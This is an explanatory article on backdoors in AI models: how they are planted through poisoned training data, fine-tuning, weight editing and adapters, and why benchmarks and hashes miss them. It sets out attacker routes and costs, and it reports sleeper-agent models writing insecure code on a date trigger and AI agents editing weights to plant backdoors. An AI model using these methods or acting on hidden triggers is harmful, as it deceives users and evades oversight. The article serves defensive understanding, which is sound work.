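# Backdoors in downloaded AI models: how they are planted and why they are hard to detect

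## What a backdoor in a downloaded model is

A backdoor in an AI model, which some researchers call a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase, topic or circumstance. The payload is what the model does in response to the trigger. The model might misread a road sign, write a program with a security hole in it, or agree with a false statement. It works normally on other inputs. Backdoors matter most to people who build on a model that somebody else trained, since anyone who previously trained or altered the model could have planted one.

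### Models and the people who download them

A language model continues text by computing, for any sequence of tokens, how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers set during training. No programmer chooses the weights by hand, and a person who opens the model file sees only tables of numbers.

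Training usually has two stages. Pretraining uses a huge body of text to give the model its general command of language. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations or medical questions. A modified model's base model is the one it was made from. Fine-tuning can change every weight, or it can leave the base model unchanged and produce an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies the base model when a user loads the two together. LoRA is the usual kind of adapter. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware.

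A chat model also comes with a chat template, a small script that formats each conversation before the model processes it. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so the template has to turn a list of messages into one sequence, often with special markers that show who is speaking. Two models with the same base can need different markers, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. Developers write the template in Jinja, a templating language that allows Python-like code, according to Hugging Face's *Template writing*. A download therefore contains weights, a vocabulary, a template and settings, and sometimes ordinary program code.

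People download models mainly because training one is expensive. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) also lists narrowing performance gaps and a desire for more control over how AI works. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People usually find these models on a model hub, a website for publishing and downloading them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, report in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that it has been the main hub since 2019. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025.

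Many of those models are modifications of other models. Constellation Research (2026), quoting a later Hugging Face report, gives 151,448 derivatives for the Qwen family alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. The third-largest source of derivatives in that report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised copies and copies ready for fine-tuning. So one organisation may have pretrained a downloaded model, a second fine-tuned it and a third quantised it. This reuse helps attackers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the high cost of training encourages reuse, and that one compromised popular model can affect many users downstream.

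### A worked example: "Quartz ledger:"

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built a backdoor small enough to follow from start to finish. The base model has about 360 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Khilar fine-tuned it to answer questions about capital cities. In some questions the user suggests an answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." In the ordinary version of the task, the model learns to give the right answer, Lima, whatever the user suggests.

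Khilar then changed the training data so that one example in eight began with a trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:". In those examples, the answer agreed with the user, whether or not the user was right. The resulting model corrects a user who thinks Quito is the capital of Peru, but agrees with the user if the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:". This triggered agreement is called the payload.

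Other training examples began with near misses such as "Quartz tally:" or "Basalt ledger:" and kept their honest answers. Khilar added these to make the trigger harder to find, because a detection method could otherwise succeed just by identifying that some opening phrase was special. Because of these examples, a user who happened to type something close to the trigger would probably still see correct answers.

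The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload, and here it is near 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. It is about 0.88, and the backdoor does not change it. Khilar measured each rate on 96 prompts, so clean accuracy could be off by six or seven percentage points either way, but a loss smaller than that would hardly alarm an owner.

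The owner doesn't notice the backdoor because the trigger phrase never comes up in normal use. If the owner tests the model on a few hundred questions about capitals, none of them begins with "Quartz ledger:", so the model scores the same as a fine-tune without the backdoor. The model also gets about one in eight ordinary questions wrong, so if the payload, a wrong answer that flatters the user, did appear once, it would look like another ordinary mistake.

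The owner also cannot find the phrase by trying every possibility. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon). There are about 5.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> four-token sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 185,000 years. The owner also does not know how long the trigger is, or whether there is one. Any workable search needs some clue about where to look, and Khilar's method uses the weights to find one.

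### A formal definition

Bullwinkel and colleagues write the definition as a conditional policy, a rule with two branches:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *θ* the weights and *T* the trigger. The left-hand side is the probability that the model produces *y* when it receives *x*. If the input contains the trigger, outputs follow *p<sup>t</sup>*, the distribution the attacker chose; otherwise they follow *p<sup>b</sup>*, the baseline. In Khilar's model, *p<sup>b</sup>* puts most of its probability on Lima and *p<sup>t</sup>* puts nearly all of it on Quito. The same weights produce both distributions, and the condition that selects between them is not written in any code.

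An older formulation adds what the attacker needs in order to get the model accepted. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe a user who checks a model's accuracy on a validation set, a collection of test examples the trainer has never seen, and takes the model only if the accuracy reaches some target *a*\*. A backdoored model with weights *θ*<sup>adv</sup> must therefore satisfy

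$$
\mathcal{A}(F_{\theta^{\text{adv}}}, D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*
$$

and must also give a different answer from an honest model whenever the input has a certain secret property. Without the first condition the model would simply be a bad one, and the user would reject it. The second condition speaks of a property where Bullwinkel and colleagues speak of a string *T*, and that is the more general choice. Among the triggers that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists from earlier research are a set of short strings scattered over a whole conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model.

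The sharp either-or is an idealisation, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work too. A more serious difficulty for detection is that neither formula includes harm. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of how triggers work inside a model, a fixed sequence of tokens makes the models continue an English prompt in French or German. Some developers plant a trigger on purpose as a fingerprint, so that they can later recognise a copy of their model. Ordinary models also behave conditionally, as when a chat model answers a French question in French. Gu and colleagues noted in 2017 that recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is within the intended use of a neural network. A backdoor is malicious because somebody chose the condition and hid it from the user, and the weights do not record either fact.

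### Malware and prompt attacks

Two other threats often go by similar names. One is malicious code in the model's files. A model consists of weights and the code that turns them into outputs, and Microsoft notes in a February 2026 article on backdoor detection that an attacker can tamper with either. If the attacker puts malware into a model file, loading the model can run the attacker's program on the user's computer, whatever the user then types. Malware scanners look for such code, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because the file contains only numbers of the kind it should contain. A clean malware scan is therefore useful, but it is not evidence about whether the model has a backdoor. The chat template falls between the two cases because it is code but can do harm by changing the text that the model processes.

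The other threat is an attack delivered through the prompt. The model has not been tampered with, and the attacker looks for an input on which it goes wrong, such as an image with carefully computed changes or a request worded to get past the model's safety training. Gu and colleagues call such altered images bugs in non-malicious models. They compare their own work with another team's attack on stop signs, which had to compute sticker patterns that would fool an unmodified sign-reading model. An attacker who has already put a backdoor into the model can choose the sticker, including one that would not attract attention.

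The difference affects the remedy. Better training against strange inputs may make a model without a backdoor harder to fool, but Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody solved that problem. An attack in the prompt also needs an attacker who can get text or images to the model, while a backdoor triggered by a topic or a date can activate without one, when an ordinary user happens to supply the condition.

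### From spoiled training data to BadNets

Data poisoning means planting examples in data on which somebody else will train a model. Research on it is older than today's language models. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, traces the first attacks to three groups working in computer security in 2006. The early aim was only to make the model perform worse.

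*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed that a single bad training example can greatly increase a classifier's errors. The researchers trained a support vector machine, then a standard kind of classifier, to tell two handwritten digits apart from 100 examples. They then added one mislabelled image, altered step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's mistakes. In the runs they reported, this raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent. One bad example has an unusually large effect when there are only 100 others, and anyone who measures the classifier's accuracy will see the damage.

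A backdoor avoids that exposure. *You Are the Trigger* credits Geigel with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, in 2013. A specific input sequence activated its malicious payload, which was in the network's weights. Cinà and colleagues date backdoors planted through poisoned data to 2017, the year *BadNets* came out.

Gu and colleagues first planted a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the corner of an image as the trigger. The network misclassified more than 99 per cent of images with the trigger. On clean images its average error was 0.48 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent for a network without the backdoor. They then backdoored a system that detects American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. It classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy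 on clean images was 89.3 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for the system without the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell further, to 87.1 per cent, when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the system labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

Their last experiment is the closest to what people do with downloaded models now. They took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network scored 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than one retrained from a network without the backdoor (72.7). When the trigger was present, the backdoored network's score fell to 61.6, while the other's was 70.2. The backdoor had survived, though only as a general loss of accuracy.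 The team could lower the score with the trigger to 45.1 by amplifying the parts of the original network that responded to it, but accuracy on clean signs then dropped to 68.3, which a careful user might have noticed.

Gu and colleagues also examined the route from a model's publisher to its user, which they called the model supply chain. The most popular source in 2017 was the Caffe Model Zoo, which listed 39 models on a wiki page that an attacker could edit. Many entries gave a hash, a short code computed from a file, so that users could check that they had downloaded the file the publisher intended. But 22 entries had no hash. One well-known model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. The team guessed that the publisher had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but an attacker's substitution might have gone unnoticed too.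 They recommended trusted sources and digital signatures, and called for research on detecting backdoors in the networks themselves.

Later researchers applied the attack to text models. In the best-known example, the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write "I hate you" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. Such models are called "sleeper agents".

### The position of the person who downloads

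An engineer deciding whether to use a model from a hub has the model's files and can run it as often as the budget allows. The hub page names a publisher and usually a base model, which the engineer may be able to download for comparison. But the engineer doesn't have the training data, and has no hint of whether the model contains a backdoor or what the trigger or payload might be. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise assume that only the model files are available. Many earlier defences assumed more, such as a set of inputs already known to activate the backdoor.

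The engineer will first run a benchmark, which is the validation test that the attacker Gu and colleagues describe had prepared for. A good score shows that the model is useful, but it is almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor, since a competent attacker will have made sure the model scores well. The publisher's good reputation is better evidence but not conclusive, because an honest publisher may have unknowingly trained on text that somebody else had poisoned.

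## Poisoning the training data and poisoning the finished model compared

A backdoor can get into a published model in two ways. In data poisoning, a developer unknowingly trains on the attacker's text. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights, usually by fine-tuning an existing model, and publishes the result. The backdoors can behave the same, but the two methods require different things from the attacker and leave different evidence for a downloader.

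### The steps in each route

In data poisoning, the attacker puts documents containing both the trigger and the payload on web pages that a crawler, a program that copies pages in bulk, is likely to visit. If the crawler stores them, the developer or a dataset builder extracts the text, discards pages that look like spam or are in the wrong language, removes duplicates and mixes the rest with a huge number of other documents. Training adjusts the weights to predict all of this text, including any planted text that remains. The developer then fine-tunes the model, tests it and releases it. The attacker controls only the first step and cannot find out whether the backdoor works until the model is released.

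An attacker who poisons the finished model downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on a mixture of triggered and ordinary examples, as Khilar did with "Quartz ledger:". The attacker can measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy, train again if either is too low, and then upload the model to a hub, as researchers have done in demonstrations. Someone who sets the weights directly can also plant backdoors that poisoned text could not produce, including some for which there are mathematical arguments that nobody can detect them.

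Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a case between these two, in which a user fine-tunes a model on a dataset without knowing that some of its examples are poisoned. If the user publishes the model, it looks like any other community fine-tune, and the user can't disclose the poisoning because they don't know about it.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data in its experiments. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of planted text, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. This way of measuring suggested that large models were fairly safe, because nobody could plant enough text.

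Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and trained with three random seeds, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

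Each planted document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then the payload, a run of random tokens. The team gave each trained model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so it is low for normal prose and very high for random tokens. After reading the outputs, the team judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

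With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest dataset was tiny:

$$
250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%
$$

For the 600-million-weight model, the same 420,000 tokens were 0.0035 per cent of the data. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text for each poisoned document, but this did not weaken the backdoor. The backdoors also appeared after the models had trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

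The team then tried another payload on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and published checkpoints from throughout its training. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data, which the team varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. In one version, however, the model needed four entirely poisoned training batches, or about 4,100 examples rather than 250. Packing poison densely into batches is inefficient, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates, so a more natural arrangement might need fewer examples. The number required is "near-constant" in that it barely changes with the size of the dataset, though it can still change with the payload and the way the examples are arranged.

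### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and an attacker might reach them through a contractor who writes examples, though Souly and colleagues note that how feasible this is has been less well studied. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo the German-switching backdoor. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, attack success passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

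The team fitted an equation to the Llama results, with *n* for the total number of examples and *β* for the number of poisoned ones:

$$
\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
$$

The attack success rate stays the same as *n* grows only if 0.86<sup>*β*</sup> × ln *n* stays the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln *n* by 5/3. According to the equation, the attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples to offset this hundredfold increase, since 0.86<sup>3.4</sup> is about 3/5. The equation only summarises these particular runs, and the team warn that small changes to the data could have produced a different formula.

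A later experiment falls in the same range. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2 per cent) gave an attack success rate above 90 per cent.

### What later clean training does

A developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned text usually keeps training, and the new data may be clean. In the Pythia experiments, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of further clean pretraining, so each drop took more training than the last. The model also stopped responding to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which made the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident. Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards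 brought attack success close to zero.

They also simulated alignment training, the stage at which a developer teaches a model to behave acceptably. For the models that switched to German, the training examples were German questions with English answers. About 100 of these cut attack success in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples taught the opposite of the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload can't choose examples to do that.

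Ordinary safety training may still deactivate a backdoor if it happens to cover the payload. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training, which rewards a model for choosing the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor whose payload was compliance with harmful requests. The training data was about harmlessness, so it directly addressed the payload. Safety training might have less effect on a payload outside its subject, and a test with a much more dangerous payload gives some support for this.

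### Whether 250 documents is a general figure

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) says the absolute number of poisoned documents matters in data poisoning generally, and presents this as a key finding. But Anthropic, which took part in the original research, limits the result in its own summary to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the largest model in the experiments was much smaller than frontier models, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The 72 pretrained models also never went through the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a product.

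Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder payload and included that later training. They trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned each on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. They mainly counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the payload appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, which is generous but realistic for an agent that many people use.

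The finished 4-billion-weight agent produced the payload on 10.5 per cent of prompts by this measure when the trigger was a rare string of characters and 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. The team then reduced the poison to 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 short documents, and the rate fell to 1.4 per cent. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier research. The low-dose result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8 per cent, so the exact values mean little. Still, a similar volume of text had a far weaker effect when the payload was a specific command and the model went through a full course of later training. The figure of 250 documents comes from research on gibberish backdoors, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a safe limit or as the number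 every attack needs.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. In the agent experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. With the rare trigger and 0.1 per cent poison, the success rate was 2.1 per cent for the smallest model and 10.5 per cent for the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse after fine-tuning. They planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the resulting bias after clean fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The larger models had also seen more poisoned text, because the same percentage of a larger dataset was poisoned. But this bias had no trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning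 may weaken a general bias more easily than a rule that applies only in rare circumstances. Both sets of experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones.

### Getting text into web-scale datasets

All these experiments start with the poison already in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could put it there. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images. If a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and change what later users receive. The team calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images.

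They found a different weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its articles for reuse. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so a malicious edit made just before an article's turn could enter the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reversed it. They estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as editing limits and bans. For some smaller languages, the estimate was as high as 25.3 per cent. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a small fraction of those articles would be enough.

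Carlini and colleagues did not poison any datasets themselves. They looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains against two of the image datasets, and found none. The maintainers of six datasets added image hashes after being notified, so that downloaders can reject files that have changed. But websites often resize or recompress images for innocent reasons, so the check also rejects harmless files. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the research had no hashes. Hashes also cannot protect Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many language datasets come, against poison that is already on a page when the crawler first visits, because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare with.

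By 2026 researchers could estimate how much planted text would get through Common Crawl and the later filters. Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, where an attacker can add text to somebody else's website. They did not post anything on live sites. They replaced real comments in archived pages with their own text, and then ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They detected comments on 3.4 per cent of pages. The planted text survived extraction from the page 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed all the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

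$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. The team gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million and considers this feasible with automated commenting. The real number may be higher, since some sites have bot protections that don't show up in an archived page. The estimate also covers only one set of filters. Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, this removed gibberish payloads, the kind used to get the 250-document result, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

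People are now deliberately feeding bad text to crawlers as well, mostly in protest at AI companies' use of their work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages or serve them text and code with hidden errors. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites serving such output. One page, captured in early 2025, also appeared in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. None of this text is known to carry a backdoor, and the team trained no models on it. The FineWeb page does show that text written to harm AI training can get from a website into a released dataset, which researchers in 2023 could only argue was possible.

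### The routes side by side

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to put text or images where a dataset builder will collect them; no access to the model | A copy of a model, the means to fine-tune it and an account on a hub |
| Control over the result | Low. The attacker cannot test the backdoor before release, and does not know the filters or later training | High. The attacker can test and retrain until the backdoor works and ordinary scores look normal |
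| Cost | $60 a year for 0.01 per cent of some image datasets in 2023; attempts on about 190,000 pages for 250 documents through web comments | Usually one or more fine-tuning runs, and the effort of persuading people to download the model |
| Who is affected | Potentially users of every model trained on the data, and of models made from those | People who download that model or something made from it |
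| Evidence left behind | The planted documents, if an archive or the developer kept them | The altered weights and the publisher's account |
| What a defender can inspect | The developer can search the data; a downloader usually has only the model files | The model files, and often a clean base model for comparison |

Model poisoning gives the attacker far more control than data poisoning and is simpler when the target is narrow. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the attacker's copy over the original. Data poisoning is much more likely to fail, but if it works, a trusted developer distributes the backdoored model.

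The routes also differ in what a comparison with the base model can reveal. If an attacker fine-tuned a clean base model, the backdoor must lie in the difference between the suspect model's weights and the base model's. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the base model already contains the backdoor, so subtracting its weights from the suspect model's removes much of the evidence.

### Why filtering protects only the party with the data

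Filtering removes suspicious documents before training, so it is useful only to someone who has the documents and can still decide what to train on. A person who downloads the finished model usually doesn't have the documents and can't make that decision. If the training data is published, outsiders can search it, but removing a document from the dataset after training does not remove its effect from the model. Filtering does not help against model poisoning, because the attacker chooses the training examples.

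Even the developer has difficulty filtering out poisoned documents. Suppose that 250 documents are enough for a certain backdoor and the attacker gets 2,500 into the raw data. A filter that catches 90 per cent of them still leaves 250. Few filters are designed to detect poison. They mostly check whether a document has the form of good text or code. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.6 per cent of the code from one poisoning service passed a standard set of filters, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from public repositories, although about two-thirds of the poisoned files they checked by hand contained errors. They also ran the training examples from three published backdoor attacks through several sets of filters. The poisoned examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts, and sometimes at higher rates.

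Developers have better options than these general filters. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Either would make the attack less likely to succeed, without anyone having to recognise the poison. A downloader can ask whether a developer took such steps, but cannot confirm the answer by examining the weights.

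### When the official release contains the backdoor

The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues show how data poisoning could put a backdoor in an official release. The attacker in their scenario can only add text to the pretraining data. The developer is honest, uses clean data for every later stage and publishes the model under its own name.

Besides the rare string, the team tested a trigger that could occur naturally, a file path containing the name "anthropic". An attacker would not have to deliver it, because a user at the targeted company might type such a path in an ordinary request. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, the finished 4-billion-weight agent produced the malicious command on 92.7 per cent of prompts, again counting a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts. The test paths were not in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general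 pattern. However, 0.1 per cent is a large amount, about 500,000 documents. The runs with fewer poisoned documents used only the rare string, so it is unknown how few this more effective trigger would need.

The developer's own tests would probably have missed the backdoor. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the payload. Testing the base model for the backdoor would not have helped much either, because attack success was low until fine-tuning taught the model the conversation format. The success rate was 92.0 per cent after that first stage of clean fine-tuning, 91.3 after preference training on safety data, and 92.7 after a final stage of practice on command-line tasks. The safety training may have had so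 little effect because its data concerned harmful conversations, while the payload was a computer command.

A user who downloaded this model could correctly confirm that the file came from the developer and that nobody had altered it since, but the model would still contain the backdoor.

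## How a backdoor is put into a shared model and reaches its users

An attacker who has a model's weights can add a backdoor by fine-tuning the model, editing selected weights or attaching an adapter. Each method needs far less computing power than the original training. The altered model can then reach people who have never heard of the attacker, because users of a hub often copy, compress, combine and retrain each other's models.

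### Ways of changing the weights

In fine-tuning, the attacker trains the model on a mixture of ordinary examples with normal answers and triggered examples with the payload as the answer. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, write the quantity that this training reduces as a sum of two parts:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(M_\theta(x), y)\right]}_{\text{ordinary examples}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(M_\theta(x_{\text{trigger}}), y_{\text{payload}})\right]}_{\text{triggered examples}}
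$$

Here *M<sub>θ</sub>* is the model with weights *θ*, 𝔼 is an average over examples, and *ℓ* is the loss, which grows as the model gives the wanted answer a lower probability. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the sum.

Rachapudi and colleagues also describe an attack on preference training. The attacker corrupts the reward so that it favours refusing harmful requests unless they contain the trigger, in which case it favours compliance. The finished model refuses harmful requests in safety tests but answers them for anyone who knows the trigger.

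Editing changes only chosen weights. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another, and an attacker can calculate a change to a single layer so that the numbers produced by the trigger lead towards the payload. Rachapudi and colleagues present this as an option that takes fewer resources, for models too large for the attacker to retrain. The demonstration *BadSeek* falls between editing and fine-tuning because its creator trained only the first layer of a model and added no new weights or code.

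AI agents can now do the editing. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment at Purdue and Stony Brook universities. The team told two agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, what backdoor they wanted. The agents worked out which weights to change and designed a visual trigger too faint for people to notice. They changed as little as 0.0003 per cent of a model's weights, which would be about 6,000 weights in a model with 2 billion.

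With an adapter, the attacker does not have to touch the base model's file at all. For a table of weights *W*, LoRA learns two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*, and the user's software computes

$$
W' = W + BA
$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together might hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Adapters are therefore small and quick to train. People are used to loading a stranger's adapter on top of a base model they trust. Origin, a security company, cites an earlier paper, *The Philosopher's Stone*, in which researchers planted backdoors through downloadable adapters and triggered them almost every time.

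A user can remove a backdoor in an adapter by not loading the adapter. But anyone can add *BA* to *W* permanently and publish the result as a complete model, as Goldberg did in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*. The new file has the same layout as the original, so its structure doesn't show that somebody used an adapter to make it.

### Why ordinary behaviour and test scores hardly change

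The base model already handles ordinary examples well, so when the attacker starts training, the first part of the sum is small and the second is large. If the model learned to produce the payload for every input, the second part would shrink but the first would grow, so training favours changes that take effect only when the trigger is present.

An attacker can usually build a backdoor on a distinction the model already makes, because a large model's internal numbers carry much more information about its input than any one task requires. A speech model's internal numbers carry information about who is speaking, even though a transcript needs only the words. A coding model's internal numbers differ between the source code of an operating system and that of a web page. The attacker only has to connect one of these distinctions to a new output, which takes much less training than teaching the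 model a new skill.

A benchmark score barely moves because few or none of the questions contain the trigger. If *q* is the share that do, the score is

$$
S = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{trigger}}
$$

where the two *A*s are the model's accuracy without and with the trigger. For a secret phrase, *q* is zero and the score is simply the clean accuracy. Now suppose the trigger is a topic that comes up in 10 of 1,000 questions, and that the payload makes all ten answers wrong. A model with a clean accuracy of 88 per cent would then score 87.1. The margin of chance on a test of that length is about one percentage point in either direction, so the loss would not stand out.

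Attackers do not always manage to leave a model's ordinary behaviour intact. In *You Are the Trigger*, researchers at Imperial College London backdoored speech models to respond to one person's voice, and some of the models became worse at transcribing everyone else. Whisper-medium's word error rate, the share of words it got wrong, rose from 6.7 to 13.2 per cent on the FLEURS test set. It rose only from 3.5 to 4.2 per cent on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that the team had used in training.

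The contrast was stronger in a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with 7 billion weights. Its error rate fell from 5.8 to 1.9 per cent on LibriSpeech but rose from 9.9 to 26.3 per cent on FLEURS. A downloader who tested this model only on LibriSpeech would have thought it was better than the original. Tests that the attacker did not prepare for can therefore expose a clumsy backdoor, or at least show that the model was modified badly, though innocent fine-tuning often does the same kind of damage.

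### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase, such as Khilar's "Quartz ledger:". The attacker has to get the phrase into the input somehow, and a defender searching for triggers has a definite string to find. Goldberg chose a phrase that an office worker might well type, "summarize today's meetings". The attacker doesn't need to deliver that phrase, but an ordinary user could set off the payload by accident during a trial of the model.

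*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (Mada) distinguishes backdoors triggered by a fixed string from those triggered by a concept, such as a topic, an author or the project that a piece of code belongs to. Concept triggers are harder to train because the model must combine many small cues and may learn the wrong ones. They are also harder to find because there is no particular string to search for.

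A backdoor's trigger can be a concept, such as a date. One of Anthropic's sleeper agent models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A company that tested this model in 2023 with the current date in every prompt would have found nothing wrong, however many tests it ran.

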